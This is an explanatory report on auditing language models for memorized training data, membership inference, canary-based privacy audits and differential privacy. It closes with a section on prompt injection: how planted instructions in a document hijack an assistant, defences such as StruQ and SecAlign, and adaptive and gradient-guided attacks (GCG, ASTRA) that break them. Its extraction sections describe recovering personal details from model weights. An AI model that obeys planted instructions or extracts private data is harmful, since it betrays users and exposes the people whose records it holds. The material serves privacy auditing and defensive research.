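The greedy test with exact matching extracted 0.61% of Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model. Using probabilities raised this to 1.42%, and allowing five edits raised it to 2.57%. The rates for newer articles, which were not in the training data, stayed close to zero. The gap between exact and near-verbatim matching can be much wider for other texts. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the near-verbatim method found 1,606 extractable windows that exact matching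 had missed, and in 80% of them the exact text had a probability of zero. Many of the differences were in spelling or punctuation, such as a space after a dash.

Allowing five edits may be too lenient for personal data. If a model reproduces a letter word for word except for the phone number, the output would count as a near-verbatim copy even though the private detail is wrong. A tester who cares about a particular detail should check separately that it matches exactly.

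### Comparing with text the model has not seen

A high probability may mean only that the text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd test, in which they asked an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model to repeat passages that they had put in the prompt. The model reproduced 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from articles written after its training. Without the second result, the first would have looked like massive memorization.

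Their remedy is a matched comparison, which turns this kind of check into a statistical test.

1. **Fix the procedure.** The tester chooses the model, the decoding method, the prefix and suffix lengths and an acceptable false positive rate before seeing any scores.
2. **Collect controls.** These are passages that the model has not seen but that otherwise resemble the passages under test in source, format and length.
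3. **Score everything in the same way.** The score is normally the probability of the suffix given the prefix.
4. **Rank the passage under test against the controls.** With N controls, its p-value is (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
5. **Claim memorization only if the p-value is no higher than the chosen rate.** Otherwise the tester makes no claim either way.

Suppose two of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage. The p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so the tester can claim memorization at a 1% false positive rate but not at 0.1%.

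The formula works because the score of an unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of N + 1 scores. Its chance of ranking first is therefore 1/(N + 1), which is also the lowest false positive rate the test can guarantee. With 99 controls, that rate is 1%, however high the passage scores, and guaranteeing 0.1% takes at least 999 controls.

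The tester can also express the same rule as a threshold. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the tester multiplies 0.001 by 5,001 and rounds down to 5. A passage must then score above the threshold, which is the fifth-highest control score. The guaranteed rate is 5/5,001, just under 0.1%.

This rate is an average over all sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With one particular set of 5,000 controls, the true rate will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false claims.

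### What the comparison changes

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data ends in December 2023. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, with 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024 as controls. Every prefix had 50 tokens, and they tried suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

With greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from its training data. The controls gave a baseline false positive rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction was only good prediction, although the test cannot identify which completions these were. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74%, but the baseline fell to 0.04%. Even those false positives came from a single control, which turned out to contain older text.

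A test can instead use the probability the model assigns to a suffix. Keeping false positives to about 0.1% required a threshold of 0.95 for 10-token suffixes but only 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes, because the model almost never gave unseen passages of that length a higher probability. After subtracting the false positive rate, the test identified 1.06% of the short suffixes and 2.64% of the long ones as memorized, even though the model reproduced fewer of the long ones exactly.

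The test's accuracy depends on its controls. If they are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce too many false positives. If some controls contain training text, the threshold can be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained training text, mostly because newer articles reused older wording. Removing them raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Testers therefore need to check the highest-scoring controls by hand, even if all the controls were published after training ended.

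Fully open models make this easier, because testers can search the training data for each control. When only the weights are public, testers usually have to rely on dates instead. *Hubble* (2025) presents a set of fully open models for memorization research. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights, and their data, code and checkpoints are public.

Some texts have no good match. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to compare the existing ones with other detective fiction and disclose that.

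To test individual books, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four older books in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author. Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, was paired with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed quotations of earlier works from the newer books, then used the highest score among each newer book's remaining passages as the threshold for the older book. For the 70B model, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which over 50 tokens correspond to averages of about 0.29 and 0.38 per token.

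By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no sign of memorization. These results have no guaranteed false positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples, and a different control book might have contained a higher score. But the finding does not depend on the exact threshold, since requiring scores 100,000 times higher lowered the three figures only to 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%.

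### Memorized, but out of reach

If a model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractable" only if it is more probable than its matched controls and a stated procedure will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

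With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing up to five edits. The rest of the 68.5% is in the weights, but sampling would not extract it. The 0.1% threshold in the 2025 book study corresponds to about 3,000 attempts, so that study's coverage figures come much closer to measuring what someone could extract than everything the models had memorized.

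The number of attempts needed to recover a passage depends on the method as well as the model. Beam search recovered near-verbatim copies of about 2% of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed, using about as much computation as 20 random samples. But it returned up to 800 candidates per passage, and someone without the book would not know which was right. Taking only the top candidate for each passage recovered 6.1% of the book exactly and 13.6% near-verbatim.

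A complete result therefore includes both the matched comparison and the number of attempts. The matched comparison is evidence of what the weights contain, which matters when deciding whether publishing the weights also publishes the text. The number of attempts is evidence of what a user could extract. A tester using a service that returns only text can examine what a user could extract, but learns very little about what the weights contain. Neither result can replace a membership test, because the passages that are easiest to extract are often not the ones that such tests flag.

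### Personal data

Famous books are among the easiest texts to extract from a model because they are long, websites quote them, and anyone can buy a copy and use a passage as the prefix. A private record can be harder to extract. It may appear in the training data only once, the sensitive part may be only a few tokens long, and a stranger may not know the words that come before it.

In tests on email, the share of text at risk depended heavily on how often an adversary could try. Melis and colleagues took 10,000 messages from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the failed energy company's email, and prompted Pythia 12B with a 50-token prefix from each to see whether it would produce the 50-token suffix. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 4.5% of the suffixes exactly. With top-40 sampling, 1.4% of the suffixes had a more than 50% chance of appearing in a single attempt, and 6.8%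 had a more than 1% chance, so about 300 attempts would probably produce any given one of them.

Those figures apply to an adversary who already has the preceding 50 tokens of the email. They also count any text, including signatures and forwarded announcements that may appear in hundreds of messages. The experiment had no emails from outside the training data for comparison, so it can't show how much of the result was prediction rather than memorization. To support a claim about privacy, the tester would need to know how many of the recovered suffixes contained private information.

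An adversary can also search for training data without supplying a prefix from it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. The responses contained an average of 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron part of its training data. The researchers had to check the addresses against that data because a model will nearly always write something that looks like an email address where the text calls for one.

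A model's output can match its training data even when the model hasn't memorized it. Many companies build email addresses from an employee's first and last names, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce a real address it never memorized. The prompt may also supply part of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a framework that controls for such cues. It covers only what researchers can infer from outputs and leaves out data added during fine-tuning.

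The most sensitive records often enter a model during fine-tuning, as with the hospital in the earlier example. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of times a personal detail appeared in the data was a poor predictor of whether the model would leak it, so a tester shouldn't assume that rare details are safe. Extraction rates also differed between languages, even when the training data was the same. Larger models revealed more personal data before any fine-tuning, so a tester should run the same prompts on the original model for comparison. Otherwise the tester may attribute a detail to the hospital's records when it came from earlier training or a guess.

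The matched comparison can also test for short secrets, such as the last seven digits of somebody's phone number. The tester keeps the surrounding text the same, substitutes 9,999 other numbers drawn at random from those the phone company could have assigned, and scores all 10,000 versions. If the real number ranks first, its p-value is 1/10,000. This comparison measures how far the real number stands out from the alternatives, which is useful because seven digits are too short for a single exact match to prove much.

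For a short secret, such as a seven-digit number, the number of sampling attempts can understate the danger. Suppose the model gives the real number a probability of 1 in 100,000 and typical alternatives 1 in 10 million. Someone using a text-only API would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the real number, and couldn't tell it from the wrong numbers in the other replies. Someone with the weights could score all 10 million possibilities and check the highest-ranked ones. This wouldn't work for a page of a novel, because there are too many possible pages to score. A privacy test of a downloadable model should therefore report where the real value ranks among the plausible alternatives, as well as how often the model produces it.

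## Testing whether a record was used in training

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The tester already has the record, so the model does not have to reproduce any of it. If the hospital's model predicts one person's notes suspiciously well, a stranger may conclude that the person was a cancer patient there.

Training lowers a model's loss on its training text, and every version of the test relies on this. The main difficulty is separating that reduction from everything else that affects how predictable the text is.

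### From the loss test to reference models

The simplest version, the loss test, flags a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. It takes a single pass through the model, but it also flags text that is merely easy to predict, such as a standard legal disclaimer.

Reference models correct for this by showing how predictable a record is even to a model that wasn't trained on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2017, when Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" to imitate the model under attack. The best-known version is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from the 2021 paper in which Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting results at low false positive rates. LiRA has four steps.

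1. **Train the reference models.** The tester trains many models with the same design and settings as the target, each on a random half of a pool of records. About half of the models therefore train on any given record.
2. **Collect losses.** For the record under test, the tester computes the loss under every reference model and separates the models that trained on the record from those that did not.
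3. **Fit two bell curves**, one to each group of losses.
4. **Compare.** The tester computes the target model's loss on the record and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

likelihood ratio = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

Suppose the reference models have an average loss of 2.0 on a record if they trained on it and 2.3 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.05, the ratio is about 20, meaning that loss is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it was not. The disclaimer might have a loss of only 0.5, but if the reference models average 0.5 on it whether or not they trained on it, the ratio is 1 and the test provides no evidence about whether the target trained on it.

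Using more reference models improves the attack, but the gains shrink as the number grows. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked a model with 140 million weights using between 1 and 256 reference models. Going from 1 to 8 reference models raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by a further 7.6%, but doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%.

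A less compute-intensive method called RMIA measures how much better the target model predicts a record than the reference models do, then counts how many other records show a smaller improvement. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for LiRA. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 compared with 0.658. Training even a few reference models takes a lot of compute if each is a large language model, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies this training as the main obstacle to routine audits.

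LiRA also has limits as evidence that a developer trained on a particular record. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that its advantage shrinks when developers take standard steps against overfitting, and that its precision falls well below earlier near-perfect figures when few of the tested records were in the training data. The scores are still useful for ranking records by risk, but the list of top-scoring records changes from run to run, so a tester should not treat one run's list as final.

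### Tests that detect the date

To measure how well an attack works, a tester needs records that were in the training data and records that were not. When the training data is secret, treating articles published before the training cut-off as members and later articles as non-members can give misleading results. Newer articles mention different people, events and products, so an attack can separate the two groups by subject matter and appear to detect training.

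Hayes and colleagues cite several papers that reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks on test sets built this way. When members and non-members come from the same source and period, such attacks often do barely better than guessing.

Membership inference is more vulnerable to this problem than the extraction tests that used newer articles as controls, because it relies on slight differences in average loss, which a change of topic could easily cause.

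The best protection is to choose members at random from a single pool, as Banaei and colleagues did with their matched pairs of documents. A tester can also run a blind check, which means trying to separate members from non-members using only the words in the documents, not the model. An AUC well above 0.5 means the test set is flawed. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) included a blind check among its comparisons. The check's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.50 on six datasets, so the words alone did not reveal which documents were members.

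### Weak signals in pretraining data

Hayes and colleagues ran the largest controlled test on models trained from scratch. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on samples of C4, a public collection of web text. The largest training sets had 50 million examples. They used 128 reference models for most attacks.

When models were trained in the ordinary way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the highest AUC any attack reached was 0.699, against a model with 85 million weights. The AUC was 0.547 for the model with 489 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Risk did not change steadily with model size because the larger models also trained on more data. When every model was trained on the same 8 million or so examples, larger models leaked more.

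These figures may be somewhat high because the training sets were random halves of a fixed pool, a design that Jälkö and colleagues showed can exaggerate leakage. But the models were small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

Tests identified training records more accurately when the model had trained on them more than once. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset. When the researchers trained the same design twice on half of the data, keeping the total amount of training constant, the AUC rose to 0.744. Most of the increase came during the second pass, since the AUC was only 0.628 after the first pass over the smaller dataset. In a longer experiment with a 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

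The extra passes made members easier to distinguish on average, but the true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not improve and in some cases fell. The most confident predictions of membership therefore did not become more reliable.

The researchers also found that longer examples were often more exposed, as were those the model saw late in training. Training another model with the examples in a different order could change many individual predictions from member to non-member. An audit of a single model is therefore better at estimating the overall rate of leakage than at identifying which people are exposed.

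Finally, they checked whether the examples that LiRA flagged were also easy to extract. Of the 1,000 examples with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members, well above the half expected from guessing. Yet extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of it appearing once. They found no correlation between membership inference risk and extraction risk. A membership test can therefore succeed on a record even when attempts to extract its text fail.

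### Stronger signals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually uses far less data than pretraining, and often makes several passes over it. If a company fine-tunes a public model on private records, anyone can also download the original and compare the fine-tuned model against it, without having to train a reference model.

Most attacks of this kind subtract the fine-tuned model's loss from the original model's loss and average the difference over the whole document. Chen and colleagues examined the differences token by token in a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The average reduction in loss was 0.393 per token for members and 0.331 for non-members, so most of the improvement was unrelated to membership. The model had learned the vocabulary and style of the dataset, which made unseen documents of the same kind easier to predict. A few specialist terms produced reductions 10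 to 100 times as large as typical fluctuations, which could dominate the average.

Their window-based attack limits the influence of such terms. It slides a short window along the document and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower total loss within it, ignoring the size of the difference. It repeats this for ten window lengths, from 2 to 40 tokens, and averages the results.

For example, fine-tuning might lower the loss on one token, a technical term in the middle of a 20-token document, by 6.0 and raise it on each of the other tokens by 0.1, even though the document was not in the training data. The average reduction is about 0.2, which could look like a sign of training. But the fine-tuned model does better in only three of the 18 three-token windows, the ones that contain the term. The document therefore scores 17%, which correctly suggests that it was not in the training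 data.

The window-based attack had an average AUC of 0.826 across the datasets (0.839 in the paper's introduction), against 0.754 for the best earlier method. The simple loss test scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on the six datasets with detailed results. On one of those six, a set of synthetic web pages, the window-based attack flagged 19.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, about twice as many as the best earlier method.

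The risk varied greatly with the model. The table shows results for one dataset of synthetic educational text.

| Fine-tuned model | AUC | Members flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.505 | 1.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.833 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.942 | 46.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.961 | 56.6% |

A tester who checked only GPT-2 would have concluded that fine-tuning on this dataset was safe.

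These results depend on having the right reference model. Without any reference model, the AUC for Pythia 2.8B fell to 0.569. It was 0.774 with a Pythia model half the size of the target, and 0.673 with GPT-J-6B, which has a different design. A company that hides which model it started from therefore makes the attack harder, though not impossible. The attack also works less well on short documents, because they contain few windows. Cutting the 512-token documents to 64 tokens lowered the AUC to 0.606.

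Training records were harder to identify after fine-tuning with LoRA than after full fine-tuning. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 14.6% of training records after full fine-tuning, 7.4% after LoRA with rank-64 matrices, and 1.8% after LoRA with rank-8 matrices. The smaller matrices also made the model somewhat worse at predicting new text, so part of the drop came from the model learning less.

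Another defence, SOFT, paraphrases some of the training text. With it, the attack did no better than guessing, and there was no loss of quality. This shows only that the attack could no longer detect the original wording, and a paraphrased medical note may still contain the diagnosis.

### The canary audit

The people who train a model can avoid many of these difficulties by adding artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and testing whether the finished model reveals their presence. Choosing at random which canaries to add ensures that the added and omitted ones are alike. Because the records are invented, anyone can inspect them without exposing a real person.

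Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) describe a complete audit of this kind in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails and followed these steps.

1. **Generate the canaries.** They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma to write realistic internal emails from a large American energy company between 1998 and 2002. They sampled the text at temperatures from 0.8 to 3, because higher temperatures produce more unusual wording. Each temperature gave a separate set of 6,000 canaries.
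2. **Plant half of them.** A random draw put 3,000 canaries into the training data and kept 3,000 out as controls. The researchers tried planting 1, 3, 10 and 30 copies of each. Ten copies made up 6.4% of the training data.
3. **Fine-tune the model.** They trained it for one pass over about 466,000 examples, using LoRA with a width of 64. This took four hours on 32 of Google's AI chips.
4. **Score every canary.** The score is the change in the log-probability of its first 60 tokens:

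   score = log P(canary under the fine-tuned model) − log P(canary under the original model)

5. **Convert the error rates into μ.** For each possible threshold, they calculated the true and false positive rates, with the planted canaries as members and the unplanted ones as non-members.

Scoring takes much less compute than LiRA because its only reference is the original model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting the canaries in the final model's training run, so that the audit applies to the model people will actually use.

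The Greek letter μ (mu) stands for a measure of how well the test separates the two groups:

μ = Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 because half of the area lies below 0. When μ is 1, telling members from non-members is as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number came from if their centres are one standard deviation apart. When μ is 0, the test does no better than guessing.

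Suppose a threshold flags 600 of the 3,000 planted canaries and 30 of the 3,000 unplanted ones. The true positive rate is 20% and the false positive rate is 1%:

μ = Φ⁻¹(0.20) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −0.842 − (−2.326) ≈ 1.48

If the scores follow this pattern at other thresholds, the test would flag about 58% of members at a 10% false positive rate and about 5% at a 0.1% rate. A single μ can then summarize the whole ROC curve, although the fit is often poor at its extremes.

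Mitchell and colleagues report the largest μ over all thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side. They also adjust the counts slightly so that perfect separation gives a μ of 7.17 instead of infinity. Taking the largest value pushes the estimate a little above zero even for a model that leaks nothing, so a small μ is hard to interpret without a confidence interval. They compute this interval by resampling the canaries' scores, which does not account for how much μ would change if they trained the model again.

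### Which canaries work

A canary must be unusual enough to stand out but regular enough for the model to learn. Mitchell and colleagues compared their generated emails with random tokens, real emails held out from the data, a repeated pair of tokens, a template filled with invented personal details, and real openings with generated endings.

The generated emails gave the strongest results overall, but the best temperature depended on the purpose of the test. High temperatures worked best for membership inference, even though the text was partly gibberish. With ten copies of each planted canary, the audit of Gemma 3 12B perfectly separated planted from unplanted canaries. Random-token canaries gave much weaker results unless the researchers planted 30 copies.

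Temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best for reconstruction, in which the model had to produce the last 10 tokens of a canary given the first 50. The measure was how many more planted canaries than unplanted ones the model completed. Like the matched comparison, this corrects for good guessing.

The best temperature also depended on how much the model could learn. On Gemma 3 1B with ten copies, canaries at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 worked best when the LoRA tables had a width of 4, and canaries at a temperature of 2 worked best at a width of 64. With full fine-tuning, even random tokens gave perfect separation. So a tester who audits a small LoRA file with random tokens may find almost no leakage even when the file leaks ordinary-looking text.

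The number of copies of a canary should match the privacy claim being tested. One copy represents a person with a single record, while ten copies represent a secret that appears in ten records, such as a phone number in an email signature. Planting many copies of very strange canaries made the finished model worse at predicting real emails, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest using fewer in a working system.

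### Leakage through synthetic data

Some organizations keep a fine-tuned model private and publish only the text it generates, hoping that these synthetic records won't expose anyone. Searching the published text for copied sentences is a weak check, because training on a record can slightly change the words and topics of many generated texts even if none of them copies it.

To audit this kind of release, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned Gemma, trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma on them, and used that copy to score the canaries. The copy was never trained on the planted canaries themselves, so any difference in scores between planted and unplanted canaries must have come through the synthetic emails. They compared this method with an older audit that counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the generated text.

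| Canaries | Copies planted | μ, pair-counting audit | μ, second-model audit | Planted canaries flagged by the second-model audit at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated emails, temperature 2 | 10 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Real held-out emails | 10 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |
| Generated emails, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.8% |

The pair-counting audit would have passed all four. The second-model audit shows that synthetic data can reveal whether a record was used in training, even without access to the model that generated the data. The leak was much smaller than through the fine-tuned model, and it shrank sharply when the researchers planted three copies instead of ten. They tested only one size of synthetic dataset, so the results don't show how much safer a smaller release would be.

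### Training with a mathematical limit

The limit that differentially private training puts on each record's influence has an exact definition. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

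A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's gradient so that no record has a large effect on a training step, and adds noise that helps hide the remaining effect.

The definition also limits every possible membership test:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If ε is 1, a test with a 1% false positive rate can flag at most about 2.7% of members. If ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so this formula sets no useful limit at that false positive rate. A matching formula for missed members still applies, but it allows a test to flag up to 99.97% of members. The table compares these limits with Chen and colleagues' measurements of their window-based attack on Pythia 2.8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

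| ε | Most that any test could flag at 1% false positives | Flagged by the window-based attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 100% | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 3.85 |
| 4 | 55% | 4.2% | 4.68 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 4.77 |

At ε = 8, the attack found far less leakage than the guarantee permits. Either the model leaks less than the worst case or a better attack would find more, and the experiment does not show which.

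### Why an audit cannot prove privacy

A successful attack proves that a model leaks at least as much as the attack found. If a test has a 20% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, then by the formula above, e^ε is at least about 20 and ε is at least about 3. This result would refute a developer's claim that ε is 1. It would be consistent with a claim that ε is 8, but would not confirm it.

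*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such checks are worth doing even when the mathematics is sound, because software can still break the guarantee, for example by the way it rounds numbers or by mishandling the seed of its random number generator. To allow for chance, an auditor uses the upper ends of the confidence intervals for both error rates, which gives a somewhat lower figure for ε.

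The usual confidence intervals require independent trials, so the traditional audit trains the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with or without one particular record. That is impractical for a large language model. Planting many canaries in one run takes much less computation, but their scores are not independent because they all come from the same model. Auditors who want to refute a formal guarantee therefore need a method designed for a single run.

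*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The auditor plants a random half of the canaries in the training data, guesses whether those with the highest and lowest scores were included, and abstains on the rest. Ignoring δ, the privacy guarantee means the auditor should do no better than if each guess had a probability of e^ε / (e^ε + 1) of being right. For ε = 1, that is 73%. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, the claim that ε = 1 is hard to believe, because the chance of doing so well would be less than 1 in 5,000 if it were true.

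A low result is much harder to interpret, because poor canaries can also produce one. Boglioni and colleagues used gradients to design better canaries for image classifiers, and in some settings these more than doubled the lower bound on ε. The models were no less private than before, so the earlier canaries had missed part of the leak.

Mitchell and colleagues saw the same problem with language models. They trained Gemma 3 1B with one copy of each canary and so little noise that the formal privacy guarantee was practically worthless. They treated a μ above 1.35, equivalent to flagging 75% of members at a 25% false positive rate, as a sign of concerning leakage. Only some of their generated emails exceeded that threshold, and an auditor using any of the older canary types would have missed the leakage. They consider a low result necessary for calling a model private, but often not sufficient.

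### The same guarantee, different leakage

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) tested whether models with the same ε are about equally private. It fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with different batch sizes, numbers of training steps and learning rates, adjusting the noise each time to keep the formal guarantee the same. It kept only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement on new text, to exclude those that were private only because they had learned little.

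In one experiment, the training data described invented authors, and the secret was the genre each author wrote in. With ε fixed at 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B revealed the genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed very little. The differences were greater with larger models, larger datasets and higher values of ε. Settings that improved the model's predictions often also increased memorization.

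This is consistent with the mathematics, because the guarantee sets only an upper limit on exposure, and two models can be below that limit by very different amounts. At ε = 8, the limit is high enough to allow almost complete exposure. The guarantee in these experiments also covered one training example at a time, while the dataset contained several paraphrases of the same material. If a fact appears in four records, the limit for all four together is four times ε, or 32.

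A regulator therefore can't approve every model with ε ≤ 8 just because one model with ε = 8 leaked little in a test. Each model needs its own audit, and its developer needs to disclose what counts as one record. For the hospital, a guarantee that covers a single note would protect a patient with 50 notes much less than one that covers everything about that patient.

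## Testing defences against prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize the minutes of a residents' meeting, and a neighbour has added a line telling any AI that reads them to finish with a limerick. If the summary ends with a limerick, the neighbour has carried out a prompt injection without access to the assistant. The user is usually the victim of such an attack, unlike in a jailbreak. If the assistant could also send email or pay bills, the same method might leak a document or divert a payment.

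The attack works because the request and the minutes reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from information, so some developers have tried to teach models the difference instead.

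### Training models to ignore planted instructions

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) describes two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. In both, special tokens mark where the untrusted text begins and ends, and a filter removes those tokens from the text itself so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. StruQ fine-tunes a base model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an instruction planted in the data, which the correct response ignores. SecAlign starts with an instruction-tuned model and uses pairs of responses to the same input, one that answers the user and one that obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second.

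Meta SecAlign is a later version with 8 billion or 70 billion weights. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta SecAlign's developers made the response pairs automatically. They took an ordinary request with some accompanying data and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. The preferred response is what the original model writes when given the data without the inserted instruction, and the rejected response is what it writes when given that instruction as its task.

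These defences did well in their developers' tests. Handwritten injections almost never worked against StruQ or SecAlign. A gradient-guided attack succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent does banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions.

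Outsiders could check these results because they had the defended models' weights. OpenAI trains models on similar principles, but Pandya and colleagues did not attack its defence because the implementation is closed.

### Why old attacks overstate robustness

A fixed test set contains injections that worked on earlier models. Developers can train a defence on the same or similar injections, so a low attack success rate may show only that the model resists familiar wording. Real attackers can study the defence and try something else. An adaptive attack simulates this by proposing inputs, scoring the results, and using the most promising inputs to propose more.

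*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One injection it found presented the attacker's action as a step needed to complete the user's request, so repeating the request didn't stop it.

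### Searching with gradients

The best-known algorithm for gradient-guided attacks is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker chooses a target output, such as a particular word, and adds a short sequence of tokens to the injection. GCG then changes these tokens in rounds, each with two steps.

1. **Estimate.** The gradient of the loss on the target output indicates which single-token replacements might make that output more likely.
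2. **Check.** The algorithm runs the model on a sample of those replacements, measures the true loss for each and keeps the best.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹²⁵ sequences of 25 tokens. Pandya and colleagues tried about 256,000 candidates in each search, so good guidance on which ones to try should matter a great deal. However, gradients may guide the search poorly, because they describe the effect of very small changes and replacing a token is a large change.

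To test whether gradient guidance helped, the researchers compared GCG with a version that picked its candidates at random. Over 50 examples, the random version did about as well. Either version could be well ahead in a single run, but averaging runs with different starting text narrowed the gap. GCG's failure against SecAlign was therefore weak evidence that SecAlign was secure.

Pandya and colleagues got better results by changing what the search optimized. A model's layers contain attention heads, which determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. Their attack, ASTRA, first looks for tokens that shift attention towards the planted instruction, concentrating on the heads that most affect the target output. It then runs ordinary GCG starting from those tokens. Both stages need white-box access. The table shows the success rates against two models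 trained with SecAlign.

| Tokens the attack could change | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 70%, somewhat below the highest in its detailed results. StruQ was a weaker defence. The researchers ran GCG, then ran ASTRA on the examples GCG had failed to break, and together the two attacks broke 38 of 40 examples on Mistral and 31 of 40 on Llama.

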